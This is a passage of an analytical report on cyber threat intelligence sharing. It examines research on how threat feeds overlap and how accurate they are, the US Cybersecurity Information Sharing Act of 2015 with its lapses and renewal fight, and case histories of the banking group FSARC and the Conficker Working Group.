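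The organisers also published a second, unchecked list alongside the checked one, but dropped it to keep false alarms down. In June they introduced a program that gave members domains to judge. PhishTank, a public site for reporting phishing, has long relied on its users' votes, although ten people cast 57.4% of the votes in an early study. The coalition's version came too late, because activity had peaked about ten days after the founding and by July members were posting fewer than ten messages a day in the public channels.

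Bouwman and colleagues suggest that the coalition's size may also have discouraged members from sharing indicators that were sensitive or that other firms could exploit commercially. They did not measure this, and their data could not separate the effect of size from that of fading enthusiasm, because enthusiasm was fading while membership was still growing. Their finding that the amount of information shared did not grow in proportion to membership is much better supported.

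### Different feeds, different threats

The coalition hoped to fill gaps in existing defences, and earlier studies had shown that the gaps were large. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) compared 47 feeds of internet addresses and eight feeds of file hashes between December 2017 and July 2018. The sources included public lists, a paid service that combines other feeds, and data from Facebook's ThreatExchange. Among addresses that scan the internet for weak machines, 73% appeared in only one feed. The figure was 88% for addresses that try to guess passwords and over 97% for the other four categories, such as spam and botnets (networks of hijacked computers). Data from 2016 had shown much the same pattern.

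Expensive feeds overlap just as little. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared feeds from two leading vendors, which one of the researchers could access as an intern at a customer. Such feeds cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. Both vendors claimed to track the same 22 attacker groups, but on average only 2.5% to 4.0% of the indicators for these groups appeared in both feeds, depending on the type of indicator. The data run from 2013 to 2018, and the researchers could match only about 30% of indicators to a group that both vendors named.

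These results are old, but newer ones are similar. *Sharing cyber threat intelligence* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2024) analyzed about 10.4 million STIX records, dated October 2014 to April 2023, from ten public sources. Only 4.1% of the records duplicated one from another source. *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (2025) matched three blocklists against a week of domain lookups by users of a research and education network in June 2025. Two of the lists had no matches in common.

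### Coverage or noise

Low overlap might mean that each feed covers only a small share of all malicious addresses and domains. For a rough estimate, suppose that two vendors each found a random sample of them. The share of vendor 1's indicators that vendor 2 also has would then equal vendor 2's coverage of the total, and vice versa. In late 2018, vendor 2 had 13% of vendor 1's indicators, and vendor 1 had 1.3% of vendor 2's. Together they would have covered only about 14% of the total.

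Vendors don't sample at random. If they watch different customers and regions, they will share fewer indicators than two random samples would, and the true coverage is higher than 14%. If they copy from the same public reports, they will share more, and the true coverage is lower. Mistakes also reduce overlap, because two vendors seldom make the same one, so a feed full of errors would appear to contain many indicators that other feeds miss.

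Li and colleagues could test one category, the scanning feeds, more directly by using a network telescope, a block of over 16 million mostly unused internet addresses. Since nobody has much reason to contact these addresses, most of the traffic that reaches them comes from machines scanning the internet. The telescope recorded 20.7 million scanning addresses in the first three months of 2018, and all the scanning feeds together contained fewer than 2% of them. Even among scanners that had probed over 10,000 of the telescope's addresses in a day, the feeds contained only about 10%.

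But 85% of the addresses in the feeds did appear in the telescope's records. Since 73% of addresses were in only one feed, over half must have been both unique and genuine, even allowing for the slightly different periods the two figures cover. Low overlap in this category mostly reflects the large number of scanning machines, so combining feeds would help. The benefit may be small, though, because the address of a machine that probes the whole internet for decades-old flaws is not very valuable.

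The evidence on malicious files is harder to interpret. The largest feed, from ThreatExchange, contained 944,257 file hashes, of which more than 99.99% appeared in no other feed. VirusTotal's scanners flagged only about 12% of a sample. Li and colleagues suggest that Facebook may face unusual threats, such as malicious browser extensions, that antivirus companies seldom look for. Most of the hashes could also be junk, and the researchers had no independent way to tell.

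Two studies from August 2026 support the case for more sources. *BotScan* (2026) describes a way to probe the internet for servers that control botnets. Of the 382 live servers it found, VirusTotal had 300 marked as malicious by at least one vendor, URLhaus had 267 and IBM X-Force had 80. VirusTotal probably had the most because it combines many vendors' findings, but one vendor's flag was enough to count, a much easier test than the coalition's rule of ten.

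*A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) estimates that security vendors' public research added 29.6 percentage points of coverage beyond other free sources. It also cites the 2.5% to 4.0% overlap between paid vendors as a sign that paid feeds would add little more. That inference seems backwards, because if two vendors share almost nothing, the second adds a great deal of new material, though its quality remains an open question.

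These results suggest that a sharing body benefits from members who collect information in different ways. Li and colleagues found no sign that larger feeds were better, and some small feeds held many indicators that the largest lacked. However, these studies all compare feeds, and none measures how much the members of a single ISAC duplicate one another's information. An organiser would need to know this to choose between adding a tenth bank and adding a first hospital.

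### Speed

Many spam domains are active for only a day, according to research that Jin and colleagues cite, so a late listing may be useless. In their own data, the public sources had 72% of malicious web addresses on or before the day those addresses reached VirusTotal. The sources were far slower with files. The first sample of WannaCry, the ransomware that spread worldwide in 2017, appeared in two of them 96 and 109 days after VirusTotal had it. Later variants took an average of 30 and 50 days to appear there.

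When both paid vendors in Bouwman and colleagues' 2020 study listed the same indicator, the second listed it more than a month after the first, on average. This comparison covers only 44 indicators, so the exact delay is unreliable. One customer interviewed for the study, who led a threat intelligence team at an oil and gas company, said that information often arrived earlier through a network of companies in the same industry than from paid providers.

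That is one person's impression, but there is some evidence that a member organisation can be quick. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) compares the blocklist of the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association whose members pool reports, with other phishing blocklists. PhishTank and OpenPhish typically listed the same domains about four days later. But the comparison seems to start from domains that the association had already listed, which would favour it.

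Threat information sometimes appears on social media before it reaches public feeds. *TIBlender* (2026) presents a system that gathers indicators from social media. Of 1,126 indicators and software flaws that also appeared in six public feeds, the system found 18.7% first. The feeds were at least as early for the rest, so social media is better suited to supplementing the feeds than replacing them.

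### Accuracy

Measurements of address feeds have found errors, although *Investigating the Temporal Dynamics of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2024) describes free public lists as known for their high accuracy. Li and colleagues found that 33 of their 47 address feeds contained at least one address that was not reachable on the internet at the time, and that 21 contained addresses belonging to popular websites, including GitHub and Dropbox. An organisation that blocked everything on those feeds would have cut off services its own staff used. These faults date from 2018, and the feeds' operators may have fixed them.

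Jin and colleagues found different problems in the newer public records. About 38% of records repeated others from the same source. In the field for the attacker's name, 19% of entries gave something else, such as the name of a malicious program. VirusTotal's scanners recognised 97% of the web addresses tested but only 40% of the domains. Only 0.09% of indicators in the older STIX format came with a rule that a security tool could use to detect the attack. Most of the records were bare hashes and web addresses, although STIX was designed to describe attackers' methods as well.

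Buyers seem to mind false alarms much more than missed threats. For the 2020 study, Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 professionals in the Netherlands and Japan. These customers valued small, selective feeds because they saved analysts' time, and hardly any worried about what the feeds left out. The head of security operations at an internet provider said that one paid source had "a negative value" because staff spent so long on its mistakes.

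This preference is understandable, but it pushes providers towards stricter filtering, because analysts notice false alarms and may never learn of a threat that a feed missed. A sharing body that sets its standards by members' complaints will probably filter too much, as the coalition did. The best level of filtering also depends on the use. Li and colleagues note that an analyst investigating a break-in can tolerate errors that would be unacceptable in a firewall. A body could therefore keep unconfirmed reports in a separate, clearly labelled list for investigators instead of discarding them.

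### What outsiders can't measure

Researchers can measure only the exchanges and data they can access. Jin and colleagues began with 84 services connected with STIX and ended with ten. They excluded 19 of the others because they were closed communities or charged for access. Li and colleagues saw only the ThreatExchange data that members shared broadly, not what they sent to selected partners. None of these studies covers the small vetted groups that practitioners trust most.

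Feeds also leave out conversations. Bouwman and colleagues did not analyse messages in the coalition's workspace, because its code of conduct protected them. Members may have used private messages to arrange takedowns of malicious websites, or met people they called on in later emergencies. The researchers think such contacts may have been an important part of the coalition's value. Their data were mostly indicators, so they cannot show whether members of a large group hold back accounts of their own failures.

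Most of the studies also lack a reliable list of real attacks to check against. They often use VirusTotal instead, which gives them the same problem as the coalition. They can't distinguish a new discovery that no scanner recognises from a mistake.

Prevented attacks are the hardest to count. Quad9 can record that it blocked a domain, but not whether the visitor would have typed in a password or whether another defence would have stopped the theft. Li and colleagues suggest that a company could record all the traffic on its own network, investigate every incident, and check which ones a threat feed would have caught. Few companies could afford this, and even fewer would publish the results.

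## What audits and lapses of the law show about government schemes

Outside researchers can measure only the exchanges that give them access. Official inspectors have had regular access to a large one, the automated feed that the US government runs under the 2015 Act, and they report on it to Congress every two years. The Act also lapsed twice, in October 2025 and January 2026, which gives a rough test of whether companies will share information without legal protection.

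### What the 2015 Act protects

The 2015 Act does not require anyone to share information, but it lowers the legal risk for those who do, at each step a company might take after a break-in like the SharePoint attacks. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) lists the main provisions.

The company first has to notice the intruder. The Act authorises it to monitor its own systems or have others do so, including a private security firm. Some defensive monitoring might otherwise break wiretapping rules, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

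The company may then share two kinds of information. One is "cyber threat indicators", such as addresses and file hashes. In the Act, the term also covers methods of getting past security controls and exploiting weaknesses, according to IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), by the inspector general of the US intelligence agencies and six departmental counterparts. The other is "defensive measures", which are techniques or tools that detect, prevent or limit an attack. The hash of the planted SharePoint file, the attackers' route into the server and a search that finds them would all seem to qualify. An explanation of why managers delayed installing patches for a year probably wouldn't.

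Before sending anything, the company must remove any personal information that it knows is there and that isn't directly related to the threat. In a server log, for example, it can leave the attacker's address but must remove the names of customers who happened to log in that morning.

The company can send the result to other companies, the government, or both. The Act protects the company from lawsuits over the sharing, and protects competitors from antitrust claims for exchanging threat information. When the information goes to the government, protection from lawsuits generally depends on using the Department of Homeland Security's channel. *CISA 2015 Reauthorization*, by the Washington law firm Wiley Rein, raises the question of whether Congress should extend this protection to companies that go straight to other agencies.

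Once the government receives the information, nobody can obtain it through federal or state public-records laws. According to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), the Act also preserves attorney-client privilege and overrides conflicting state law. Regulators can't use the information to act against a company's lawful activities, but they can use it when they write cybersecurity rules. This exception weakens the protection for a company whose main fear is new regulation, and Wiley Rein lists it among the provisions Congress might narrow.

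The Act protects the sharing, not the company's conduct before the attack. Customers whose data the intruder stole can still sue over poor security.

### The automated feed

The Act required the Department of Homeland Security to set up a way for agencies to receive threat information from outside the government. The department does this through Automated Indicator Sharing, CISA's computer-to-computer feed. CISA hides the contributor's name. Software looks for personal data, and a person reviews whatever it flags. CISA also gives each item an opinion score so that recipients can filter out weaker items.

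The feed consists of three collections. All participants can see one, federal agencies share another, and a much smaller one serves organisations that have signed the separate agreement for the department's programme of analysts' reports. The system costs CISA about $1 million a month on average, according to DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a review by the Department of Homeland Security's own inspector general. The review also gives the feed's record since it opened:

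| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Items shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | Not given |
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

The inspector general had already criticised the decline in September 2024, in a report on the years 2021 and 2022. The Record quoted its finding that total participation had fallen from 304 to 135, and FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* highlighted the 93% fall in volume since 2020. The inspector general mainly blamed CISA for having no strategy to recruit and keep participants. A commentary from the SANS Institute objected that the inspector general had based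 the verdict on these two figures.

Participation and volume also fell at different times and for different reasons. Half the participants left between 2020 and 2021, but volume fell by only 18%. Few others left in 2022, yet volume fell by 92%, because one federal agency that had shared about 9 million items stopped taking part. A recruitment drive might have brought back some participants, but the volume could not have recovered unless that agency returned.

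The recovery in 2024 had an equally narrow cause. In March, a private cybersecurity platform joined and began passing on its customers' contributions. It supplied 89% of that year's public collection and 83% of the federal one. Each share is about 4.4 million items, so the platform probably sent one set of items that went into both collections and that the total of 10.3 million includes twice. Without the platform, the public collection would have held roughly 545,000 items, compared with 514,000 in 2023.

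The totals are therefore a poor measure of how willing organisations are to share. The feed depends on one or two large contributors even more than the COVID-19 coalition did, and it can lose most of its content when one of them leaves.

DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing* (2022) found that CISA made little progress in improving the quality of shared information in 2019 and 2020, when participation was highest. One reason was that few participants shared any information.

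The inspectors have had trouble finding out what users think. For the 2025 review they approached 135 participants and heard from ten. All ten were private organisations and found the feed useful. Their answers can't explain why the feed had about 200 fewer participants in 2024 than in 2020.

### What agencies did with the information

The 2015 Act requires the inspectors general of seven departments and offices to report jointly. For 2023 and 2024, IC OIG and the others concluded that sharing had improved, and that agencies generally shared promptly and handled information properly. The previous joint report had also found sharing adequate despite some barriers, according to Mondaq. These findings are mostly about compliance and rest on officials' statements and small samples. The Homeland Security inspectors, for example, checked 17 unclassified items for each year. None of the reports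 estimates how many attacks sharing prevented.

The agencies' own accounts are less favourable. The number of items in the feed rose almost tenfold between 2023 and 2024, but the Justice Department's intake fell from 184,310 to 123,172, and the Energy Department's rose only from 180,790 to 274,972. One Treasury security team chose not to connect to the feed and got the department's indicators through AlienVault, a commercial platform. It reported that information from CISA arrived weeks or months after the attackers had been active. The Commerce Department complained that many items lacked the context needed to judge whether they were still relevant.

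Participants told CISA that the volume of data bothered them less than the difficulty of finding what was relevant to their own industry. Some ignore unsorted data and use feeds made for their sector instead. Automated Indicator Sharing does not group its data by sector, so a hospital and a gas pipeline operator get the same list. Sector centres sort data for their members, which may be why some organisations prefer to receive government information through them.

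CISA has also stopped sending classified indicators to companies. Through Enhanced Cybersecurity Services it shared 2,315 classified items with a small number of infrastructure partners in 2023, then closed the service that December. It had decided that the likely successes of sharing classified indicators this way did not justify the technology and staff time required, even though access to secret intelligence is supposed to be the government's great advantage over private sharing bodies.

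Privacy was one of the main concerns in Congress when it debated the law, according to the Congressional Research Service. So far the inspectors have found little to justify it. Officials at all seven departments and offices said they had received no notices about personal data that someone had failed to remove. Senior prosecutors could not recall a case in which information shared under the Act was used as evidence, although the Justice Department doesn't track such cases. These findings ought to reassure companies as well as their customers.

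Federal agencies are also reluctant to share information, even though they have no competitors and little to fear from antitrust law. DHS OIG reports that some agencies prefer to keep their information within government. Others don't want to spend staff time preparing it for outsiders, or doubt that they have anything new to offer. Liability can't be the main explanation for the agencies' reluctance, and companies may hold back for the same reasons.

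### The two lapses

The Act's ten-year term expired at the end of September 2025, just as a funding dispute shut down much of the federal government. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), which relies on CISA's guidance, the protections were not in force from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026. Congress first extended them to 30 January 2026, then to 30 September, and most recently to 11 December. The February extension changed only the end date, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026).

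Information that companies had shared before the law lapsed stayed protected, but information they shared during the lapse was not. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, warned that the loss of protection might discourage companies from sharing with the government and with one another. In *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?*, Morrison Foerster thought the risk had grown most for exchanges between private companies.

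The federal feed could continue without the Act, because the Department of Homeland Security had begun building it under other powers. But four days before the Act expired, DHS OIG reported that CISA had no final plan for the feed. Officials expected its volume to fall if the Act lapsed, and said they would then weigh its value against its cost. In its formal reply, CISA said it had no near-term plan to close the feed.

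The inspectors' counts stop at the end of 2024, so evidence about the lapses consists mostly of impressions. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) reported that the first lapse apparently had a limited effect on sharing, but gave no figures. Michael Daniel, who heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he had not seen "too much change" without a long-term renewal, but he thought the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more.

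The members of Daniel's alliance are among the least likely to stop sharing, because they sell security and must contribute to keep their access to its data. A hospital that shares as a favour has less to lose by waiting for its lawyers' advice.

The lapses were also short, and companies had reason to expect a renewal. The February 2026 renewal applied retroactively from 30 September 2025, according to Wiley Rein, so it covered companies that had kept sharing. The confidentiality agreements that members of sector centres sign would have remained in force throughout. Because the first lapse coincided with the government shutdown, the shutdown could have caused a fall in sharing with federal agencies. Daniel told Roll Call that CISA had sent out fewer alerts over the year, which he attributed to cuts in staff and money.

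Neither the exchange of threat information between companies nor the market for security services collapsed during the six-week lapse, though the Congressional Research Service warns that both "may collapse" without the Act's explicit permissions. A lapse of several years might have a different effect, because contracts would come up for renewal and new lawyers would review them.

### The fight over renewal

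In November 2026, 35 business associations representing banks, airlines, energy companies, hospitals and water utilities asked Congress to renew the Act until 2035. They argued that AI can find and exploit software flaws at machine speed, so defenders have to share information quickly, which depends on legal certainty (MeriTalk, *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, 2026). Several associations had already told House leaders that a lapse would endanger Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws (Federal News Network, *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December*, 2026).

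Wiley Rein credits the Act with enabling a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into American telephone networks. The FBI praised the cooperation between government and companies in that case. But the companies were victims of a foreign intelligence operation and badly needed the government's help, so they might well have cooperated without the Act.

The House has passed a defence bill that includes the ten-year renewal. The bill would add a definition of AI to the Act and require the government to keep its ability to share indicators in real time. A procedural vote to begin debate on the Senate's version failed in July because of disputes over military action against Iran and the size of the budget, not over information sharing.

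Senator Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the Act, won't support a long renewal without a free speech amendment that would bar federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict what users post. His objection doesn't concern threat information either. He is angry about CISA's efforts during the Biden administration to influence how platforms handled posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses Paul of confusing the Act with the agency, which has the same acronym.

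The Act's definition of a cybersecurity threat already excludes anything the First Amendment protects, so a political post doesn't count as one. But the definition wouldn't stop an official from calling a platform about the post, which Paul wants to forbid. His demand is serious, and he could in principle pursue it in a separate bill, though attaching it to a law that many industries want renewed gives him far more leverage.

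The Act expires on 11 December 2026, six days after this writing. Negotiators are discussing a stopgap funding bill that would run into late March, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026). Earlier funding bills have extended the Act, and this one probably would too.

The dispute may then change, because Democrats won a 56–44 majority in the next Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) names Maggie Hassan as the committee's incoming chair, and she co-sponsored Peters' bill for an unchanged ten-year renewal. Daniel prefers a medium-term extension, which would give Congress time to rewrite the definitions for AI.

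### Meetings without a shield

The Act protects particular kinds of information, but it is less clear how far it covers a long conversation in which executives and officials compare weaknesses, plans and likely targets. For years they held such meetings under the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which the Department of Homeland Security ran until abolishing it in 2025. According to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, CIPAC gave participants liability protections that let executives discuss incidents as a group without antitrust or regulatory risk.

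The department took about 15 months to create a replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), which it formed in mid-2026. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) describes four types of council, which cover single sectors such as energy, threats that cross sectors, industries that fit no recognised sector, and the risks of one region. This design is broader than a set of sector centres and could suit industries that the 1998 directive overlooked. ANCHOR-CI has an initial term of two years, which the department's secretary can extend.

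The new charter leaves out CIPAC's liability protections. Errol Weiss, chief security officer of the health sector's ISAC, said industry leaders had relied on those protections to speak candidly, and that the government had to deal with the legal risks that keep companies quiet. His organisation's members would benefit from the protections, but he also sees what they will and won't discuss. Nobody has yet compared what companies say in the new councils with what they said in the old ones.

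Legal protection might matter more for such meetings than for an automated feed. An internet address gives a plaintiff's lawyer little evidence, but notes of a meeting in which two competing pipeline companies agreed to stop buying from an insecure supplier could lead to an antitrust case.

### The European arrangement

The European Union encourages sharing without offering legal protection like that in American law. Under Article 29 of its NIS2 directive, adopted in 2022, member states must let organisations exchange threat information voluntarily and must help them set up sharing arrangements. These can include suppliers and organisations that the directive doesn't otherwise regulate. Governments may set conditions for the information that public authorities contribute. Organisations under the directive must tell the authorities when they join or leave an arrangement.

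NIS2 contains no general immunity from lawsuits over sharing and no exemption from competition law. According to its preamble, sharing arrangements should comply with the EU's competition and data protection rules. The closest protection is in Article 30, under which a company must not acquire additional obligations because it voluntarily reported to the authorities.

The directive combines this voluntary sharing with compulsory reporting. An organisation that suffers a significant incident must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month. The United States passed a reporting law for critical infrastructure in 2022. Bureaucracy Times reports that CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for the detailed rules, which have been under review at the White House since October 2026. For now, the American system relies more on voluntary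 sharing.

European experience suggests that sharing bodies can form without American-style liability protection, since centres existed in many EU countries before NIS2. However, European companies may need that protection less than American ones, because they generally face fewer class actions and less compulsory disclosure of documents before trial.

### How much liability matters

Legal fears are not the only obstacle to sharing, and for routine indicators they are probably not the largest. European professionals surveyed for ENISA ranked them in the middle of their list of obstacles, and Sedenberg and Dempsey's American interviewees had noticed no rise in sharing after the 2015 Act. The feed lost two-thirds of its participants while the Act was fully in force, and the alliance's head saw little change when the Act lapsed.

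Industry still insists that legal protection is essential, and a November 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office gives that view some support. Experts consulted for the report called uncertainty over liability a key reason why companies hesitate to share information about AI tools voluntarily, according to Bureaucracy Times. They also said that the 2015 Act, which predates generative AI, makes AI-specific threats hard to report. The report's 16 policy options include long-term liability protection. This is expert opinion about a new kind of threat, which the Act's definitions fit least well, so it doesn't settle whether liability holds back ordinary sharing.

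The Justice Department told the joint inspectors that some companies still believed sharing could raise legal and antitrust problems. Others expected cooperation with law enforcement to hurt their business or bring regulatory trouble. They held these beliefs in 2023 and 2024, when the Act's protections applied. Either they didn't know about the protections, didn't trust them, or feared something the Act doesn't cover, such as a lawsuit over the break-in itself. Renewing the same law until 2035 wouldn't solve any of these problems. In November 2026, with the Act still in force, the president's AI task force was again discussing how infrastructure companies could report attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA.

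The Act may matter most to company lawyers, who rarely appear in studies of sharing. They often have to approve a company's entry into a sharing body, and a statute that expressly permits sharing makes that decision easier. Once the company has joined, its analysts may never think about the law again, so interviews with them would miss the Act's effect. A study of a six-week lapse would miss it too, because few companies decide whether to join in any given six weeks. Daniel's remark about organisations that put off starting fits this explanation, though he offered it only as a possibility.

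Protection also costs the government little, and the inspectors have found no harm to privacy from it. These are good reasons to renew the law even if the benefits are modest, but weaker reasons to treat renewal as the main remedy, because it would not resolve the agencies' complaints about late, unsorted and unexplained information.

CISA could test this better than anyone else has. Its system receives indicators in real time, so it should be able to compare what private contributors sent in October 2025 with what they sent in September and December. The comparison would be much more informative without the one large platform.

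## Case histories of groups that grew, split or lost their funding

The inspectors could not determine from ten survey replies why organisations had left the federal feed. Fuller records exist of how members joined, disagreed and left in four other American groups. The first serves banks, the second was a coalition of volunteers, the third serves state and local governments, and CISA runs the fourth.

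### The banks that formed a smaller group

One of Sedenberg and Dempsey's interviewees thought that banks, though rivals, had been willing to share information through FS-ISAC because each knew that the others were "on the other ends of the trades". That reasoning fits the large banks better than the membership as a whole. FS-ISAC had about 7,000 members by October 2017, and a bank the size of Goldman Sachs would probably be little affected if a small credit union failed. Growth also gave the centre more to manage. In 2016 it sold Soltra, its information-exchange platform, to a commercial company because running it had become too burdensome. Some interviewees were unsure what to make of the sudden sale, while others took it as a sign that the centre had matured.

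In October of that year FS-ISAC (2016) announced a new body, the Financial Systemic Analysis and Resilience Center (FSARC). The chief executives of JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Wells Fargo, Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, State Street, Morgan Stanley and BNY Mellon founded it, according to FSARC's *Financial Systemic Analysis & Resilience Center Appoints Scott DePasquale As President*. FSARC began as a subsidiary of FS-ISAC, so the banks did not have to leave the larger body to join it.

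What these banks had in common may have mattered more than FS-ISAC's size, which Sedenberg and Dempsey suspected was why they formed a separate group. The Department of Homeland Security had designated them as critical to the US financial system, according to CyberScoop's *Big banks form new cyber resilience center*. They also wanted to look for weaknesses that could bring down the financial system, whereas FS-ISAC mostly helps firms spot attacks. To do that, a bank has to describe how its systems are connected and which suppliers it relies on. This information is much more sensitive than an attacker's address, and most of FS-ISAC's 7,000 members would have had no use for it. The banks might have wanted a separate group even if they had trusted every member of FS-ISAC.

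The group's later expansion also counts against the idea that members must be alike. In October 2020 it became an independent organisation, the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk (ARC), and extended its work to energy companies, according to FS-ISAC's *FSARC to become ARC and expand focus on resiliency* (2020). A power company and an investment bank do very different work, but a bank can't trade for long without electricity. Both also appear on a government list, dating from a 2013 executive order, of private systems whose failure in a cyberattack could be catastrophic for national security. The ARC therefore covered more industries but still selected members for their importance.

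In AFCEA's *Bridging the Gap Between the IC and Private Assets of National Importance*, the ARC's director of intelligence, Chris Button, describes how it worked in 2021. He called it "a fairly small group, all things considered". The listed finance and energy firms paid for it. Its analysts ranked the risks to members' critical systems and studied those systems down to the software and hardware. They then explained the systems to US intelligence agencies so that the agencies could recognise threats to them.

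Members of the ARC do not tell one another everything, even though the group is small and hand-picked. Button said the ARC removes names, encrypts data, deals with firms one at a time on the most sensitive matters, and collects only as much as it needs. Its members evidently still need a go-between.

The ARC may since have narrowed again. 1LoD's *Todd Sullivan*, an undated profile of the ARC's chief risk officer for financial services, describes the organisation as "a coalition of financial services firms" and leaves out energy. 1LoD writes for people who manage risk at banks, so the profile might stress the part of the ARC's work that interests them.

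FS-ISAC still had nearly 7,000 member firms in October 2020, about as many as three years earlier, so the smaller group did not cause a mass departure. These figures are rounded, and they don't show whether the eight banks shared less with FS-ISAC.

### The volunteers who fought Conficker

Conficker was a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. It appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows machines whose owners had not installed a patch Microsoft had released the month before. Every day the infected machines calculated the same list of 250 domain names and tried to contact them for instructions. The worm's author had to register only one of these names to send new instructions. But anyone who worked out the formula could calculate the list in advance and register all 250 names first.

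The security company FireEye had tried this a few weeks earlier against another network of hijacked computers. The company kept the criminals out for about two weeks, until it could no longer afford to, and they regained control.

The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study commissioned by the Department of Homeland Security, describes how a coalition formed to block the domain names used by the Conficker worm. In late January 2009 Microsoft asked Neustar, the company that ran the .biz domain, to block the worm's names. Neustar's Rodney Joffe then asked ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, to waive its registration fees. ICANN said it had never had such a request before, and agreed. On 28 January the Shadowserver Foundation, a security group, opened an email list on which nearly everyone already knew one another. The core members met at a conference in Atlanta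 the following week. When Microsoft announced the coalition on 12 February, the coalition had registered every Conficker name for the next ten days.

A small group was enough for this stage because three companies, VeriSign, Afilias and Neustar, ran most of the domains involved. Then the author released a new version that, from 1 April, would generate 50,000 names a day across more than 100 countries' domains. The coalition had less than three weeks to win over the national registries, many of which had little contact with security researchers. Some wanted a court order before they would block a name that somebody already owned, and one accused ICANN of threatening it. Most cooperated, and on 1 April the coalition blocked every name.

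The growth that made this possible strained the group. By late March at least 300 people were on the email list, too many to make decisions, and some members feared the worm's author was reading it. The coalition had already begun to split in mid-March, into subgroups for management, analysis of the worm, domain registration, data, clean-up and publicity. About a dozen largely self-selected people made the key decisions. The smaller lists also gave members a chance to vet one another again. Nearly everyone the Rendon Group interviewed thought the split was necessary, and many wished they had made it sooner. Their main complaint was that the subgroups shared too little with one another, which left even some leaders without a view of the whole effort.

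Members could also see whether others were doing their part, which is rare in a sharing body. Volunteers checked whether each of the day's domain names had been blocked. A single unblocked name was enough to let the malware's author in, so even the smallest registry mattered. An ISAC has no comparable way to tell whether a silent member is doing its part.

The coalition left people out mainly because nobody thought to ask them. One interviewee estimated that 80–90% of its members had worked together on earlier threats. A researcher who joined more than a month after it formed recalled that "nobody invited us". Another never considered joining because he had not been asked. SRI International, a research institute, had no one in the coalition when it published an analysis of the worm on 4 February, but members passed the analysis around. SRI's analysis of the new version, out by 8 March, helped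 the coalition prepare for April. Members therefore relied on outside work that they could easily have missed. They also had no system for contacting internet service providers, which could have reached the owners of infected machines, and went through personal acquaintances instead.

Personal trust has another limit when the threat is a worm. Three interviewees pointed out that nobody can choose who gets infected, and one added, "At some point you have to give information to those you don't trust."

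The coalition's members included competing antivirus companies, and its data had commercial value. Records of which computers were infected could help a firm sell repairs or help a criminal find victims. The coalition therefore moved the data to Georgia Tech, which competed with none of the members, and agreed on rules for access. It was less successful at sharing credit. Days before the joint announcement, a news article credited two companies with the plan, and some members suspected others of claiming credit for everyone's work.

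Interviewees said the US government took information and returned little. One described the government's part as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge", although federal money had paid for SRI's research. Officials from several countries' police forces joined the email lists but contributed nothing formally. Some US officials used members' research word for word in classified briefings without naming the source. Besides being discourteous, this could make one early guess seem to have two independent sources.

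The coalition regarded keeping the author from controlling the network as its biggest success, though it only made control much harder. In March its members missed a few domain names by mistake, and nearly a million machines updated themselves to the new version. On 8 April the author installed other malicious software on infected machines through direct connections between them, which bypassed the domain names. The coalition acknowledged that it had failed to clean up the infected machines. At least five million were still infected when the study was written, and nobody had identified the author.

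Much of the work was unpaid, and members did it at night and at weekends. Several said they had burned out. One thought that Zeus, another network of hijacked computers, had grown so large partly because "we were all working on Conficker".

The study recommends that future groups start small but make room for growth, form subgroups early, agree in advance who may use and publish data, and hire two or three staff to support the volunteers. Nobody interviewed wanted a permanent organisation for all threats, because each threat needs different people. However, these recommendations reflect members' views. The Rendon Group interviewed 15 members, let core members correct the draft, and wrote the summary of recommendations with them. People who never got into the group had little chance to comment. The study's criticism of the government deserves more weight, because the government paid for the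 study.

### The local governments that had to start paying

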